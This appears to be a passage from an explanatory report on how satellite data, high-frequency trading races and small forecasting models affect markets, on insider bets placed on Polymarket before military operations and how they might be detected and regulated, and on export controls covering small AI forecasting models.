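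Across the retailers, when the fill rate's growth was 4.9 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), sales growth at existing stores was about 0.8 points higher, a large difference given that sales growth averaged only 1.3%. The car counts were informative even though the images covered only 58% of the average retailer's stores, the satellites passed over only around midday, and clouds and trees hid some of the cars.

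Retailers' share prices often jump when they announce their quarterly results. The researchers tested a strategy that bought shares in the 25% of retailers whose fill rates had grown most and sold short the 25% with the weakest growth. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. Over the three days around the announcement, the bought shares beat comparable shares by about 1.7%, and the shorted shares trailed theirs by about 3.1%, even after the borrowing fee.

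Only a large investor could profit from this strategy. The data cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, before processing. The sample has about 93 announcements a year, which gives 23 shares to buy and 23 to short. With $10,000 in each trade, the strategy would earn about $11,000 a year before ordinary trading costs. If the data cost $300,000, a trader would need about $276,000 in each trade to cover that cost.

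All of this is lawful, because someone who buys a photograph of a retailer's car park has no duty to the retailer to keep it confidential. However, Katona and colleagues compare the data's economic role to that of inside information.

### What changed when coverage began

To measure the effect on other investors, the researchers matched each retailer with an average of 2.4 rivals of similar size that had no satellite coverage. They then calculated

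effect = (change at covered retailers) − (change at rivals over the same period)

For example, if spreads rose by 0.4 cents at the covered retailers and fell by 0.2 cents at the rivals, the estimated effect of coverage would be 0.6 cents. Subtracting the rivals' change removes the effects of industry-wide events, such as a recession.

Short sellers became better at picking retailers that were about to announce bad results. Individual investors' purchases became a worse guide to results. In the days before bad news, these investors bought more than they sold, while short sellers increased their bets. The spread between buying and selling prices widened by about 0.6 cents a share, or 19% of its average, as the dealer's formula predicts when some customers know more. The effect was concentrated in smaller, younger and more volatile retailers.

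The evidence on spreads is stronger than the evidence on individuals' trades. The researchers had to infer which trades came from individuals by looking for prices just above or below a whole cent, and a later experiment by other researchers found that this method missed 65% of such trades. Other versions of the method gave similar results for individuals' purchases. RS Metrics also chose which retailers to cover, so they may have differed from their rivals in other ways, though the two groups followed similar trends before coverage began.

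### Racing to a stale price

Satellite data gives its buyers an advantage that lasts for days, while other firms spend heavily to be a few millionths of a second faster than their rivals. When the price of US share futures falls in Chicago, related shares elsewhere should fall too, but for a moment some offers to buy them remain at the old price. The first trader to reach such an offer can sell at that price, unless whoever made the offer cancels it first. Economists call this latency arbitrage. The traders have all seen the same public news, so the outcome depends only on their speed.

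Ordinary market records don't show these races because they leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message, including the failed attempts, to and from the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. In the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, each share had about 537 races a day, roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's, but the exchange processed it first because of small random delays inside its computers.

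The races accounted for about 22% of trading in FTSE 100 shares, and six firms won 82% of the races. An average race was worth about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other investors about 0.5 basis points of what they trade, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Applied to share markets worldwide, that rate comes to about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The global figure is rough because it rests on nine weeks of data from one exchange.

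### Small models beside the exchange

A Raspberry Pi would be far too slow to win such a race. TiRex-2 takes about 120 milliseconds per update on the Pi, at least 12,000 times the usual winning margin. A trader 10 kilometres from the exchange is also 50 microseconds behind one next door, because a signal in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 metres in a microsecond. Trading firms therefore rent space for their computers inside the exchange's data centre, a practice called co-location.

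Many of these firms use small recurrent models to predict the next price movement, set their own prices or hedge. The fastest models run on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips with circuits that engineers can reconfigure for a single task. In a 2026 audit, STAC, which tests trading technology, found that an FPGA system from the company myrtle.ai completed 99% of its forecasts in under 2 microseconds with the smallest of three test models, and in under 8 with the largest. NVIDIA's *Achieving Single-Digit Microsecond Latency Inference for Capital Markets* reports 4.6 to 4.7 microseconds for the smallest model on one of its GPUs. The two systems differ by under 3 microseconds on that model, which is a large part of a 5-microsecond winning margin.

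At these speeds, moving the data can take longer than making the forecast. On another NVIDIA GPU, a small model with 160,000 weights took 3.5 microseconds on average, including 2.4 microseconds to pass the input to the GPU and coordinate with the main processor. Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *In-Network Market Prediction Using Machine Learning and Limit Order Books*, avoid part of this delay by running the model inside the network switch that the market data already passes through. The switch keeps a running list of unfilled orders and predicts whether the price will rise or fall, over 10% faster than a server. In a combined version, the switch returns high-confidence predictions itself and passes the other cases to a larger model on a server. The switch handled about 45% of the traffic alone, and the error rate changed by around 3% on average. Hong and colleagues measured speed and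 prediction errors, so their results don't show whether the system would make money.

These models use very little energy per forecast. In an earlier STAC audit, myrtle.ai's system made 1.4 million forecasts a second with the smallest model, using about 0.0004 joules for each, although the whole system drew about 600 watts. A TiRex-2 update on the Pi uses more than a thousand times as much energy, but the models are very different. Low power is useful because space beside the exchange has limited electricity and cooling. NVIDIA acknowledges that its larger data-centre GPUs may be unsuitable there.

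Saving power does little to reduce the bill, however. According to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Amends Co-Location Cabinet Bundles* (2026), the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) proposed in June to charge $16,500 a month, plus $10,000 at the start, for a bundle of network connections and part of a cabinet with 2 kilowatts of power. The first year would cost $208,000. Electricity for a year at a constant 2 kilowatts would cost only about $2,600 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The NYSE's filing with the SEC, the US markets regulator, shows that it also dropped a 1-kilowatt bundle. That bundle had cost $14,000 a month, only $1,000 less than the 2-kilowatt bundle at the time.

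Firms also have to pay engineers. *FinHardBench* (2026) explains that engineers must keep redesigning FPGA systems as exchanges change their data formats, traders change their strategies and new chips replace old ones. Even if the model is tiny and free, firms spend a lot on a place to run it and people to maintain it.

### What a downloaded model earns on shares

An outsider can avoid the races by forecasting returns over days or weeks, when a few microseconds hardly matter. Noguer i Alonso and Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, compared six ready-made models with five kinds of model trained on each share's own history. They used shares in five large US companies, including Apple and Amazon, and the ready-made models did better in eight of the ten tests.

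Even the best models barely beat a forecast that the share price would not change. Their errors were smaller by about one part in a thousand. If the no-change forecast was wrong by 1.5% on average, the better model would be wrong by 1.4985%. The improvement was statistically significant for only one model on Amazon and one on Google. Noguer i Alonso and Franklin did not test whether any of the forecasts would make money after trading costs.

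Rahimikia, Ni and Wang ran a much larger test in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) and updated it in November 2026. Every day from 2001 to 2023, each model ranked US shares by the return it forecast for the next day. A simulated trader bought the top tenth and shorted the bottom tenth. The researchers compared the foundation models with CatBoost, an established method that combines many decision trees. The table gives results for models that saw the previous 512 trading days, and the last column subtracts 0.2% for each of 252 trading days a year.

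| Model | Yearly return before costs | Yearly return after a charge of 0.2% a day |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 47.0% | −3.4% |
| Chronos, as downloaded | 20.2% | −30.2% |
| Chronos, retrained from scratch on US share returns | 36.8% | −13.6% |
| TimesFM, retrained on global share returns and artificial series | 50.8% | +0.4% |

The downloaded version of Chronos would break even only if costs were about 0.08% a day. Further training on financial data reduced its return before costs to nearly zero. Training it from scratch on financial data worked much better, which suggests that patterns learned from electricity or traffic data are of little use for predicting share prices.

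The daily charge is harsh, because the simulated trader pays it even on shares kept from the day before. With lower charges for large companies, based on estimates of real trading costs, the retrained TimesFM would earn about 5% a year and CatBoost about 1%. With a charge of 0.4% a day, every model in the cost comparison would lose money. A strategy that traded less often might do better, but the study did not test one.

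There are other reasons to doubt that even these profits would last. Before costs, the downloaded Chronos earned 63% a year on the smallest quarter of companies and lost about 1% a year on the largest quarter. Shares in small companies are usually the most expensive to trade and the hardest to borrow for short selling. All the models' returns also weakened towards the end of the test period. Developers released the downloadable models after much of that period, so the training data may have included information that traders could not have had at the time.

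A downloaded model therefore gives an outsider no reliable edge in shares. Computing power is not the obstacle, because the retrained TimesFM has 20 million parameters, about a quarter as many as TiRex-2, and should run on a Raspberry Pi. Rahimikia and colleagues have published their models, so an outsider can use the better ones, but every competitor can use them too.

### Who is harmed by a better-informed trader

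Suppose an individual buys 100 shares at $50 in a retailer whose car parks are emptying. The retailer then reports bad results, the price falls by 3%, and the buyer loses $150. Satellite data makes the seller more likely to be a fund that knew the car parks were emptying, rather than another ordinary investor who got out by luck. It doesn't cause the loss, because the bad results were coming anyway.

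The wider spread also costs this buyer about 30 cents, as it does anyone else who trades 100 of the shares. Katona and colleagues don't claim that all of the short sellers' profits came from individuals. Some of the losers were probably other professionals who hadn't bought the data.

Defenders of informed trading argue that it makes prices more accurate, which helps later buyers pay a fair price and investors direct money to better-run companies. They also point out that collecting information costs money, so nobody would collect it if prices immediately revealed it to everyone. Some evidence supports the benefits. Katona and colleagues cite research by Mukherjee, Panayotov and Shon, who found that oil prices reacted more to official inventory figures after cloudy weeks, when satellites had a poorer view of the storage tanks. In clear weeks, traders had apparently worked out more of the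 news already. *Dividend Policy in the Era of Big Data* argues that car counts also help outside investors monitor a retailer's managers.

The retailers' share prices before announcements, though, became noticeably more accurate only about three years after satellite coverage began, while the funds could profit from the start. The retailers were also going to publish their results within weeks, and knowing them slightly sooner is worth a lot to a trader but probably much less to anyone deciding whether to build a shop. *Is Information Risk Priced?* found that retailers more exposed to this kind of unequal information had higher share returns afterwards. One interpretation is that investors demand extra return for the risk of trading with someone better informed, which would make it more expensive for those companies to raise money.

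Spending on speed is harder to defend. Trading would correct a stale price almost immediately whichever firm traded first, and no company makes a better investment because its share price was right 10 microseconds earlier. If every trading firm doubled its speed, they would all spend more and the same firms would probably win.

Fast traders reply that they also offer prices at which others can trade. This is true of the six leading firms in London, which made about 42% of the offers that racers took. Aquilina and colleagues also agree that electronic markets have made trading cheaper overall. But those benefits don't depend on the races, and the researchers estimate that removing them, for instance by matching orders in frequent batches, would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They find some truth both in the writer Michael Lewis's claim that the market is "rigged" and in a lobbyist's claim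 that widespread latency arbitrage is a "myth". At 50p per £10,000 traded, the races cost a household very little, but they cost a fund that trades £1 billion a year about £50,000.

### Cheap models and exclusive data

A hobbyist and a hedge fund can use the same free forecasting models. This narrows the gap between them when both work from public price histories, although neither is likely to earn much after costs.

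Cheaper forecasting may instead hurt small investors when someone controls the data. Suppose a fund could earn $1 million a year from a satellite feed but must spend $700,000 a year on a forecaster to use it. The fund would pay up to $300,000 a year for the feed. If a free model did the job equally well, the fund would pay up to $1 million. The seller could then raise the price, making the feed even harder for a small investor to afford. Space beside an exchange could become more expensive for the same reason.

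Competition between sellers may not remove this advantage, because the richest funds can buy data from more than one. Orbital Insight, a rival to RS Metrics, began selling car counts in 2015, and Quartz expected the advantage to fade as new companies made satellite images cheaper. Cheap AI could also reduce the cost of turning images into counts, since RS Metrics employed people to check its software's work. But Katona and colleagues found that an investor with both companies' data could earn more than one with RS Metrics' data alone.

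None of these studies directly measures whether cheap models narrow or widen the gap. The models will most likely narrow it where the data are public and widen it where a few sellers control the data. Any widening would probably be worst for people who trade shares in small companies, where Katona and colleagues found the largest increases in spreads and Rahimikia and colleagues found the most predictable returns.

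## Bets placed on Polymarket before military operations

A soldier who knows the date of a raid has a duty to keep it secret, unlike an investor who buys satellite images of car parks. In 2026, US and Israeli prosecutors charged several people with using military secrets to bet on Polymarket. Such bets can do harm by taking money from traders who don't know the secret and by pushing up a public price that the enemy can see.

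### The raid on Caracas

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, before dawn on 3 January 2026. In April, prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army's special forces. The charges were the first in the US over prediction-market bets, according to Michigan Public (2026).

The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* sets out the allegations. Van Dyke worked on the operation from about 8 December and opened a Polymarket account around 26 December. He then placed about 13 bets, all on "yes", on questions such as whether Maduro would be out of power by 31 January. He staked $33,034 and made a profit of $409,881. If every contract paid out, he bought them at an average of about 7.5 cents per $1 contract. Prosecutors say that he later asked Polymarket to delete the account, falsely claiming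 to have lost access to his email.

Van Dyke pleaded not guilty, and his trial opened in New York on 8 December. His lawyer, Mark Geragos, told the jury that Van Dyke had not used secret information and had placed the bets before the order to seize Maduro existed, as ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro’s capture* (2026) reports. The defence has also suggested that the military's policy on such betting was unclear, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*.

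The possibility of a US attack was public, since Polymarket had been offering contracts on it since 2025. The argument about the order is weaker, because knowing that a detailed plan exists is valuable even before anyone approves it. The trial has opened, but the jury has yet to decide whether Van Dyke used that knowledge.

In *Precision-Guided Predictions*, an opinion article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Peter Burns writes that the price of a bet on Maduro's removal rose from 7% to 38% in under two hours, about 40 minutes before US troops arrived. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention this jump. Van Dyke may not have caused it, because prosecutors date his bets from 27 December to 2 January, and other traders may have been buying in the final hours.

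### Strikes on Iran and Yemen

According to Israeli indictments of February 2026, reported in Ynetnews' *An Air Force major knew about the date of the attack*, a reserve major in the air force attended a classified briefing in June 2025 and told a friend on WhatsApp which night Israel would attack Iran. The friend, a civilian, bet that the strike would happen before July, told five other people and won $162,663, which the two men split. JNS's *After secret briefing, IAF reservist allegedly told friend to bet* puts their total winnings at $152,331.

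Prosecutors say the pair made about another $5,000 from a strike on Yemen in September 2025. In January 2026, the friend placed bets on a new strike on Iran but cancelled one after reading that investigators were looking into such trades. The charges against the major include passing on classified information and accepting a bribe. The friend also faces a charge of aggravated espionage.

Israeli prosecutors charged another air force officer in May, and police arrested a third, also a major, in August on suspicion of breach of trust. The officer charged in May claimed that "the entire Israel Air Force is involved in gambling", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen*. He said this in his own defence, so it is poor evidence of how common the practice is.

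The bets on the first strikes of the 2026 war with Iran are weaker evidence of inside information. Burns writes that 12 new accounts made $330,000 from them. The Jerusalem Post describes an anonymous user who won nearly $200,000 by correctly picking 28 February when the market put the chance at 17%. New accounts and good timing justify an investigation, but they don't prove that anyone had inside information. A bet at 17% wins about one time in six if the market's estimate is accurate, and journalists rarely write about the users who picked the wrong day. The 12 accounts may also belong to one person, in which case their winnings came from a single successful guess.

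In August, NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that US federal authorities were preparing charges against a serviceman suspected of making more than $1 million from bets on US action against Iran and Venezuela. No charge seems to have become public by early December.

### How much a price jump gives away

Bayes' rule shows how strong a clue the reported jump in Maduro's contract was. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

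odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the event is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

A price of 7% corresponds to odds of 7/93, or 0.075. A price of 38% corresponds to odds of 38/62, or 0.613, which is about 8.1 times as large. The rise from 7% to 38% would therefore be the right size if traders had seen evidence that was about eight times more likely to appear if the event was coming than if it wasn't. The jump would itself be evidence of that strength if, for example, similar jumps came before 40% of raids and in 5% of comparable periods with no raid.

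Someone who watches the market may start from a different estimate. The table applies the same evidence to four of them.

| Estimate before the jump | Estimate after the jump |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.6% |
| 7% | 38% |
| 20% | 67% |

Even the first row could change a bodyguard's decision. Suppose that losing the president is 200 times as bad as moving him for a night, and that moving him always prevents his capture. Moving him is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a raid exceeds 0.5%. A bodyguard who put the chance at 0.1% before the jump would keep the president where he was, then move him once the jump raised that estimate above 0.5%.

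The calculation assumes that the price jumps because someone knows about a planned attack. In a market with few offers, one wealthy gambler acting on a hunch could move the price just as much. An attacker could also buy "yes" before several nights when nothing is planned, so that the defenders learn to ignore the price, much as decoys can mislead a forecaster of drone attacks.

Burns suggests watching the amount of money traded as well as the price, but he is wrong that a 15% chance backed by $15 million shows that someone with large resources believes they have an advantage. Every purchase needs a seller, so if $15 million changes hands and the price stays at 15%, the sellers were as willing as the buyers. Heavy trading can just mean that many people are following the news. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) counts more than $832 million traded in a group of suspicious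 US-Iran markets, and much of that money may have come from people with no inside information.

None of these cases shows that a target escaped because of a market price. US forces found Maduro at his residence, and the Israeli military reported no operational harm from the bets in the February indictment, according to Calcalist's *Israelis indicted over Polymarket betting using classified military intel*. Israel's security authorities still called such betting "a real security risk", according to Reuters' *Israel indicts reservist, civilian over betting on military operations* (2026). That seems right, because an enemy needs to notice only one genuine signal to ruin an operation.

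### Watching hundreds of markets at once

Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so anyone can follow them, though usually without learning the traders' names. A low-power forecasting model could monitor the markets by forecasting a normal range for each one's price or trading volume over the next hour and raising an alert when the real figure fell outside it. At the speed TiRex-2 reached on the Raspberry Pi, a single board could check about 200 markets every minute.

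A much simpler program could do some of this too, for instance by raising an alert whenever a price doubles within two hours. Working out which alerts matter is harder. Suppose each of 200 markets jumps for innocent reasons once every 200 days. The program would then raise about 365 false alerts a year. If four secret operations also caused jumps that year, only about 1% of the alerts would be genuine.

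An event forecaster could help by reading the news after each alert. If public reports explain the new price, the watcher can ignore the jump. If this check removed 95% of the false alerts and none of the genuine ones, about 18 false alerts would remain alongside the four genuine ones, so 18% of the alerts would be correct. A year of these checks with Afifi and colleagues' small model would cost about $4, plus any charges for web searches. The percentages are invented, but they show that cheap forecasts would be more useful for explaining jumps than for finding them.

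A trader who spots a suspicious bet could copy it, which is probably lawful because the bet is public. But copying is profitable on average only if the alert comes before the price has fully adjusted, because someone who buys at 38% makes no profit on average if 38% is the right price. Copying also raises the price and makes the leak more visible. A trader who knows that others are copying can make a conspicuous purchase, wait for them to follow, and sell to them at a higher price.

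An enemy could use the same alerts as a warning. In October 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that hostile intelligence services can track service members' bets to anticipate American movements, targets and timing (Stassis, 2026, *Pentagon cautions personnel against betting using insider information*). A poor state or an armed group could afford this as easily as a large intelligence service. But none of the cases described here involves a government or armed group acting on such an alert, or anyone using a cheap forecasting model to produce one.

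The third use is to catch insiders. A fast alert could help here, since a military that learned of suspicious buying several hours before a raid could postpone the raid. The exchange would have to be discreet, though, because if it froze the market, everyone watching would know it suspected a leak.

### How well studies can find insiders

*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Gómez-Cram and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, covering 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trades. It uses a sign-randomisation test, which randomly switches some of an account's trades between buying and selling, recalculates the profit, and repeats this many times. An account looks informed if its actual profit is higher than nearly all of the randomised results.

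The researchers classed 3.14% of accounts, or about 54,000, as informed. Most of the people behind these accounts could simply be good forecasters. The researchers identified 1,950 accounts, about one in 900 of all accounts, as candidates for trading on non-public information.

The number of actual insiders among the 1,950 depends on the false-alarm rate, the share of honest accounts that the method flags by mistake. Suppose 500 of the 1.72 million accounts belong to insiders, and a method catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It would flag 400 insider accounts and about 1,720 honest ones, so about four in five flagged accounts would be honest. The real rate is hard to measure because researchers would need a large set of accounts known to be honest or dishonest, and courts have ruled on hardly any. For now, such a list is a reasonable starting point for investigators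 but a very poor basis for punishing anyone.

Testing accounts for a long record of success would also miss many of the relevant traders. Van Dyke's alleged account was about a week old, and its 13 bets all depended on the same operation, so they were closer to one lucky guess than to 13. Another approach is to measure how much of each market's price movement came before the news. If Burns' figures are right, the rise from 7% to 38% before the news was a third of the contract's total rise to 100%. This measure can show that information probably leaked, but not who leaked it. *ForesightFlow* (2026) proposes a similar leakage score and argues for using it in real time.

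*Information Leakage at Population Scale* also found that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts with a deadline, such as whether a strike will happen by a certain date. These contracts are a sensible place to look first for insider trading, but the figure could represent as few as seven out of eight cases, and it excludes undetected insiders.

An exchange has information that outside researchers lack, such as email addresses and payment details. Polymarket says it found the Maduro trades itself and alerted the Justice Department (Fortune, 2026). By August it had referred dozens of its traders to the department (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). A referral shows only that the company suspects a trader, and the number of referrals is of little use in estimating how many insiders it misses.

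### Whether existing law covers these bets

Burns argues that public servants can "legally and easily" profit from secrets in this way because no federal standard defines an insider on a prediction market. Prosecutors disagree, and in ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026) they describe an old theory of fraud, in which Van Dyke promised to keep information confidential and then used it for personal profit. His nondisclosure agreement covered revealing secrets by "conduct" as well as by words. The prosecutors' argument seems strong for anyone who has signed such a promise, whatever kind of market they use.

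The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts, is in a less secure position. Its separate civil case against Van Dyke is its first for insider trading in event contracts, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026). The CFTC treats the Maduro contract as a swap, a type of financial contract it can police. Van Dyke's lawyers argue that a bet on geopolitics is not a swap, so the agency has no case, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC’s First Event-Contract Insider Trading Lawsuit Challenged*.

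In October the CFTC proposed adding event contracts to the definition of a swap (Tupikova 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). This would remove the doubt for future cases, but it also lets the defence argue that the old definition was unclear. The agency also wants to confirm its exclusive authority over prediction markets, and some states object because they regard many of the contracts as gambling. Courts are divided, and in July a federal court in New York refused to stop the state from applying its gambling laws to Kalshi's sports contracts (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets*).

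Even after a conviction, someone who lives near an air base and sees bombers take off could probably still bet legally on a strike, just as an analyst can trade after counting lorries, because they have not promised anyone secrecy. Their bet would reveal the strike through the market price as much as an insider's would. Israel's prosecutors avoided the question of what counts as insider trading by relying on laws against bribery and revealing secrets.

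### Rules, bills and clearance forms

Banning contracts on war is the most direct way to stop prices from revealing a raid, but US regulation has moved away from bans. On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule on event contracts and the public interest, as Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports. The rule replaces blanket bans with a two-step test, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026). CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) says the rule covers contracts on war and terrorism and takes effect 60 days after publication. A case-by-case test may allow some war contracts that a ban would have stopped. Under a ban, however, traders could move to exchanges abroad that US regulators can't easily supervise.

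A second CFTC rule should make insiders easier to identify. From 29 January 2027, exchanges must collect data on their traders' identities, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). This would help investigators connect several new accounts to one owner, but it would have been less useful in the Israeli case, where the officer allegedly had a friend place the bets.

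In Congress, the proposed Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act would punish public figures who enrich themselves through these markets. The Jerusalem Post reported that at least two bills to ban such bets were pending in August. Burns objects that punishing the trader does not solve the intelligence problem, since the price has already moved by then. But the threat of punishment could deter some people from betting, so the objection is a reason to do more, not to reject the bill.

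After Van Dyke's arrest, Congressman Eugene Vindman and 15 other members of Congress asked the Pentagon to prohibit service members from betting on national security, according to his office's *Vindman Leads Bipartisan Effort*. Hegseth's October warning covered only bets that use inside information. A ban on all national security bets would be easier to enforce, because nobody would have to prove what a soldier knew. It would also stop soldiers from making bets based on public news.

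Burns proposes changes to two US security forms, neither of which is government policy. SF-312, the nondisclosure agreement for classified information, would state that using secrets to profit from event contracts breaks the agreement. SF-86, the questionnaire for people seeking sensitive posts, would require them to disclose large prediction-market accounts. The first change would be easy to make and would make it much harder to claim that the rules were unclear, even if prosecutors are right that the agreement already covers such bets. The second is weaker because someone planning to misuse a secret could leave the account off the form or use a friend's.

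The exchanges also discipline their own users. In April, Kalshi fined and suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own elections, according to Extra 96.9. An exchange can act much faster than a court, but it earns money from trading and may not want to drive away large customers. The Trump administration has supported the industry's growth, and the president's eldest son has advised both Kalshi and Polymarket and invested in Polymarket, ABC News reports. These incentives and ties are a good reason not to rely on the exchanges alone, although the administration's Justice Department did prosecute Van Dyke.

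### The case for allowing informed bets

Supporters of prediction markets argue that informed bets make prices more accurate, the same defense that others make of informed share trading. If everyone with special knowledge had to stay out, a price would reflect only what the public already knew. This is a serious argument for many questions. For example, an engineer who doubts that a bridge will open on time could make a forecast more accurate by betting, and the public would benefit from knowing sooner.

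The argument that insider trading informs the public is much less convincing for a secret raid. Learning about the raid two hours early does the public little good unless civilians can use the warning to escape, and soldiers could die if the target learns of it. An insider who buys in small amounts to keep the price low also adds little to the public's knowledge while still taking other traders' money. If ordinary traders expect to face insiders, they will demand better prices or leave, which could make the market less accurate on other questions.

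In the early 2000s, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to get the benefits of a prediction market without opening it to public betting. It developed the Policy Analysis Market, in which intelligence analysts would have traded forecasts about stability in the Middle East. The agency cancelled it in July 2003, one day after its public unveiling, when politicians and the public objected to betting on death. Burns says the backlash ended the project, not any analytical failure. That is fair, but the project ended before anyone could find out whether the market worked.

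The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence later concluded that such markets could help analysts overcome pressure to agree with one another. An internal market could let officials bet on classified information without showing the price to an enemy. DARPA's critics would still object to profiting from deaths, but small prizes for accuracy could replace large cash winnings, such as the $400,000 a soldier made from knowing the date of a raid. The government would still get much of the benefit that supporters claim for informed bets.

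## Export controls and release rules for small forecasting models

Laws on secrets and betting apply to people, but governments also regulate AI models themselves, by controlling who may receive a model or by placing duties on the companies that train large ones. These rules barely apply to small forecasting models, which are far too small for the size-based rules and fall outside US export rules once their developers publish them. Rules on sensitive data and on the armies that use forecasts can apply more broadly.

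### How far a small model falls below the thresholds

Several rules use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, as a rough measure of what the model can do. A common estimate is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. In a time-series model, a token is one patch of the series. TiRex-2 has 82.5 million parameters. Suppose its developers trained it on a trillion tokens, a generous assumption, since Google trained the first TimesFM on only about 100 billion time points. The total is then

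6 × 82.5 million × 1 trillion = 4.95 × 10^20

or about 5 × 10^20 operations. Two data-centre GPUs, the number that trained TiRex-2, could do this in about a week if each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second. They would need about 400 years to reach 10^25.

| Threshold | Operations | Multiple of the TiRex-2 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| EU draft line for general-purpose models | 10^22 | 20 |
| EU final line for general-purpose models | 10^23 | 200 |
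| EU line for models with systemic risk | 10^25 | 20,000 |
| US control on model weights, now withdrawn | 10^26 | 200,000 |

Even if the estimate were ten times too low, TiRex-2 would be below every line in the table.

### The US control on model weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced AI models. Exporters would have needed a licence for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) notes that the rule did not cover open models, whose developers publish the weights.

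Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule, and a senior official told the agency not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS formally withdrew the rule 18 months later, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The 2026 rule, in force since 19 November 2026, concentrates on chips and data centres. For example, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

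The government has also controlled individual models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department lifted the restriction on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

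Lawfare reports that the order covering Anthropic's models was the first time the US had applied export controls to an AI model, and that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download the day after the order. The order took effect quickly because Anthropic ran its models on servers it could switch off. The developers of TiRex-2 cannot switch off a copy on someone else's Raspberry Pi. The law firm Paul, Weiss warns that action after release may fail when a model is open source.

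Checks before release also miss small forecasting models. In August 2026, the Trump administration showed AI companies its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. The framework exempted open-weight models, though officials said they were considering including them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Including them would still do little about small forecasters, because the reviews are for the most advanced models.

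### Why publishing a model frees it from export rules

US export rules do not cover unclassified software or technology that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website counts as making it public, according to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's unofficial online text of the rules, as of August 2026. Under these rules, a developer who publishes a forecasting model this way needs no licence and does not have to find out who downloads it.

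There are two exceptions. Some published encryption software remains controlled, and so do files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. The government could presumably add a third for forecasting models, but it would be much harder to write because a file for printing a gun has an obvious purpose, while the weights of TiRex-2 are the same whether the user forecasts electricity demand or drone attacks.

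A new exception would also not affect copies that people already have. Just Security argues that export controls on open-source models would be porous and would disrupt innovation. Both objections are especially strong here because TiRex-2 takes up only 0.32 GB and fits on a cheap memory stick.

### Military end-use controls

Export rules can also depend on what the buyer intends to do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* requires a licence to send any item covered by US export rules to Russia or Belarus if the exporter knows it is for military use or the armed forces. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, the rule covers only items on a list. A separate rule on military intelligence covers any item going to several of these countries, including China.

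The definition of military use covers anything that "supports or contributes to" the operation or maintenance of listed military equipment. This could include a forecasting model that helps aim artillery or schedule engine repairs.

If a US company trains an attack forecaster for a Russian army unit and emails it to the unit, the company needs a licence, which BIS has a policy of refusing. If the company instead posts a general forecaster online and the same unit downloads it, the model counts as published and the rule does not apply. The control therefore can't stop the unit from downloading a published model, but it can stop a supplier from customising one, training soldiers to use it or providing updates.

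Even when the rule applies, the government has to show what the exporter knew. The National Security Policy Center (2025) calls this "near impossible" for code and model weights and suggests that policymakers look for ways to regulate transfers of weights. That might be feasible for a few very large models, but it is hardly feasible for small models that people can send as message attachments.

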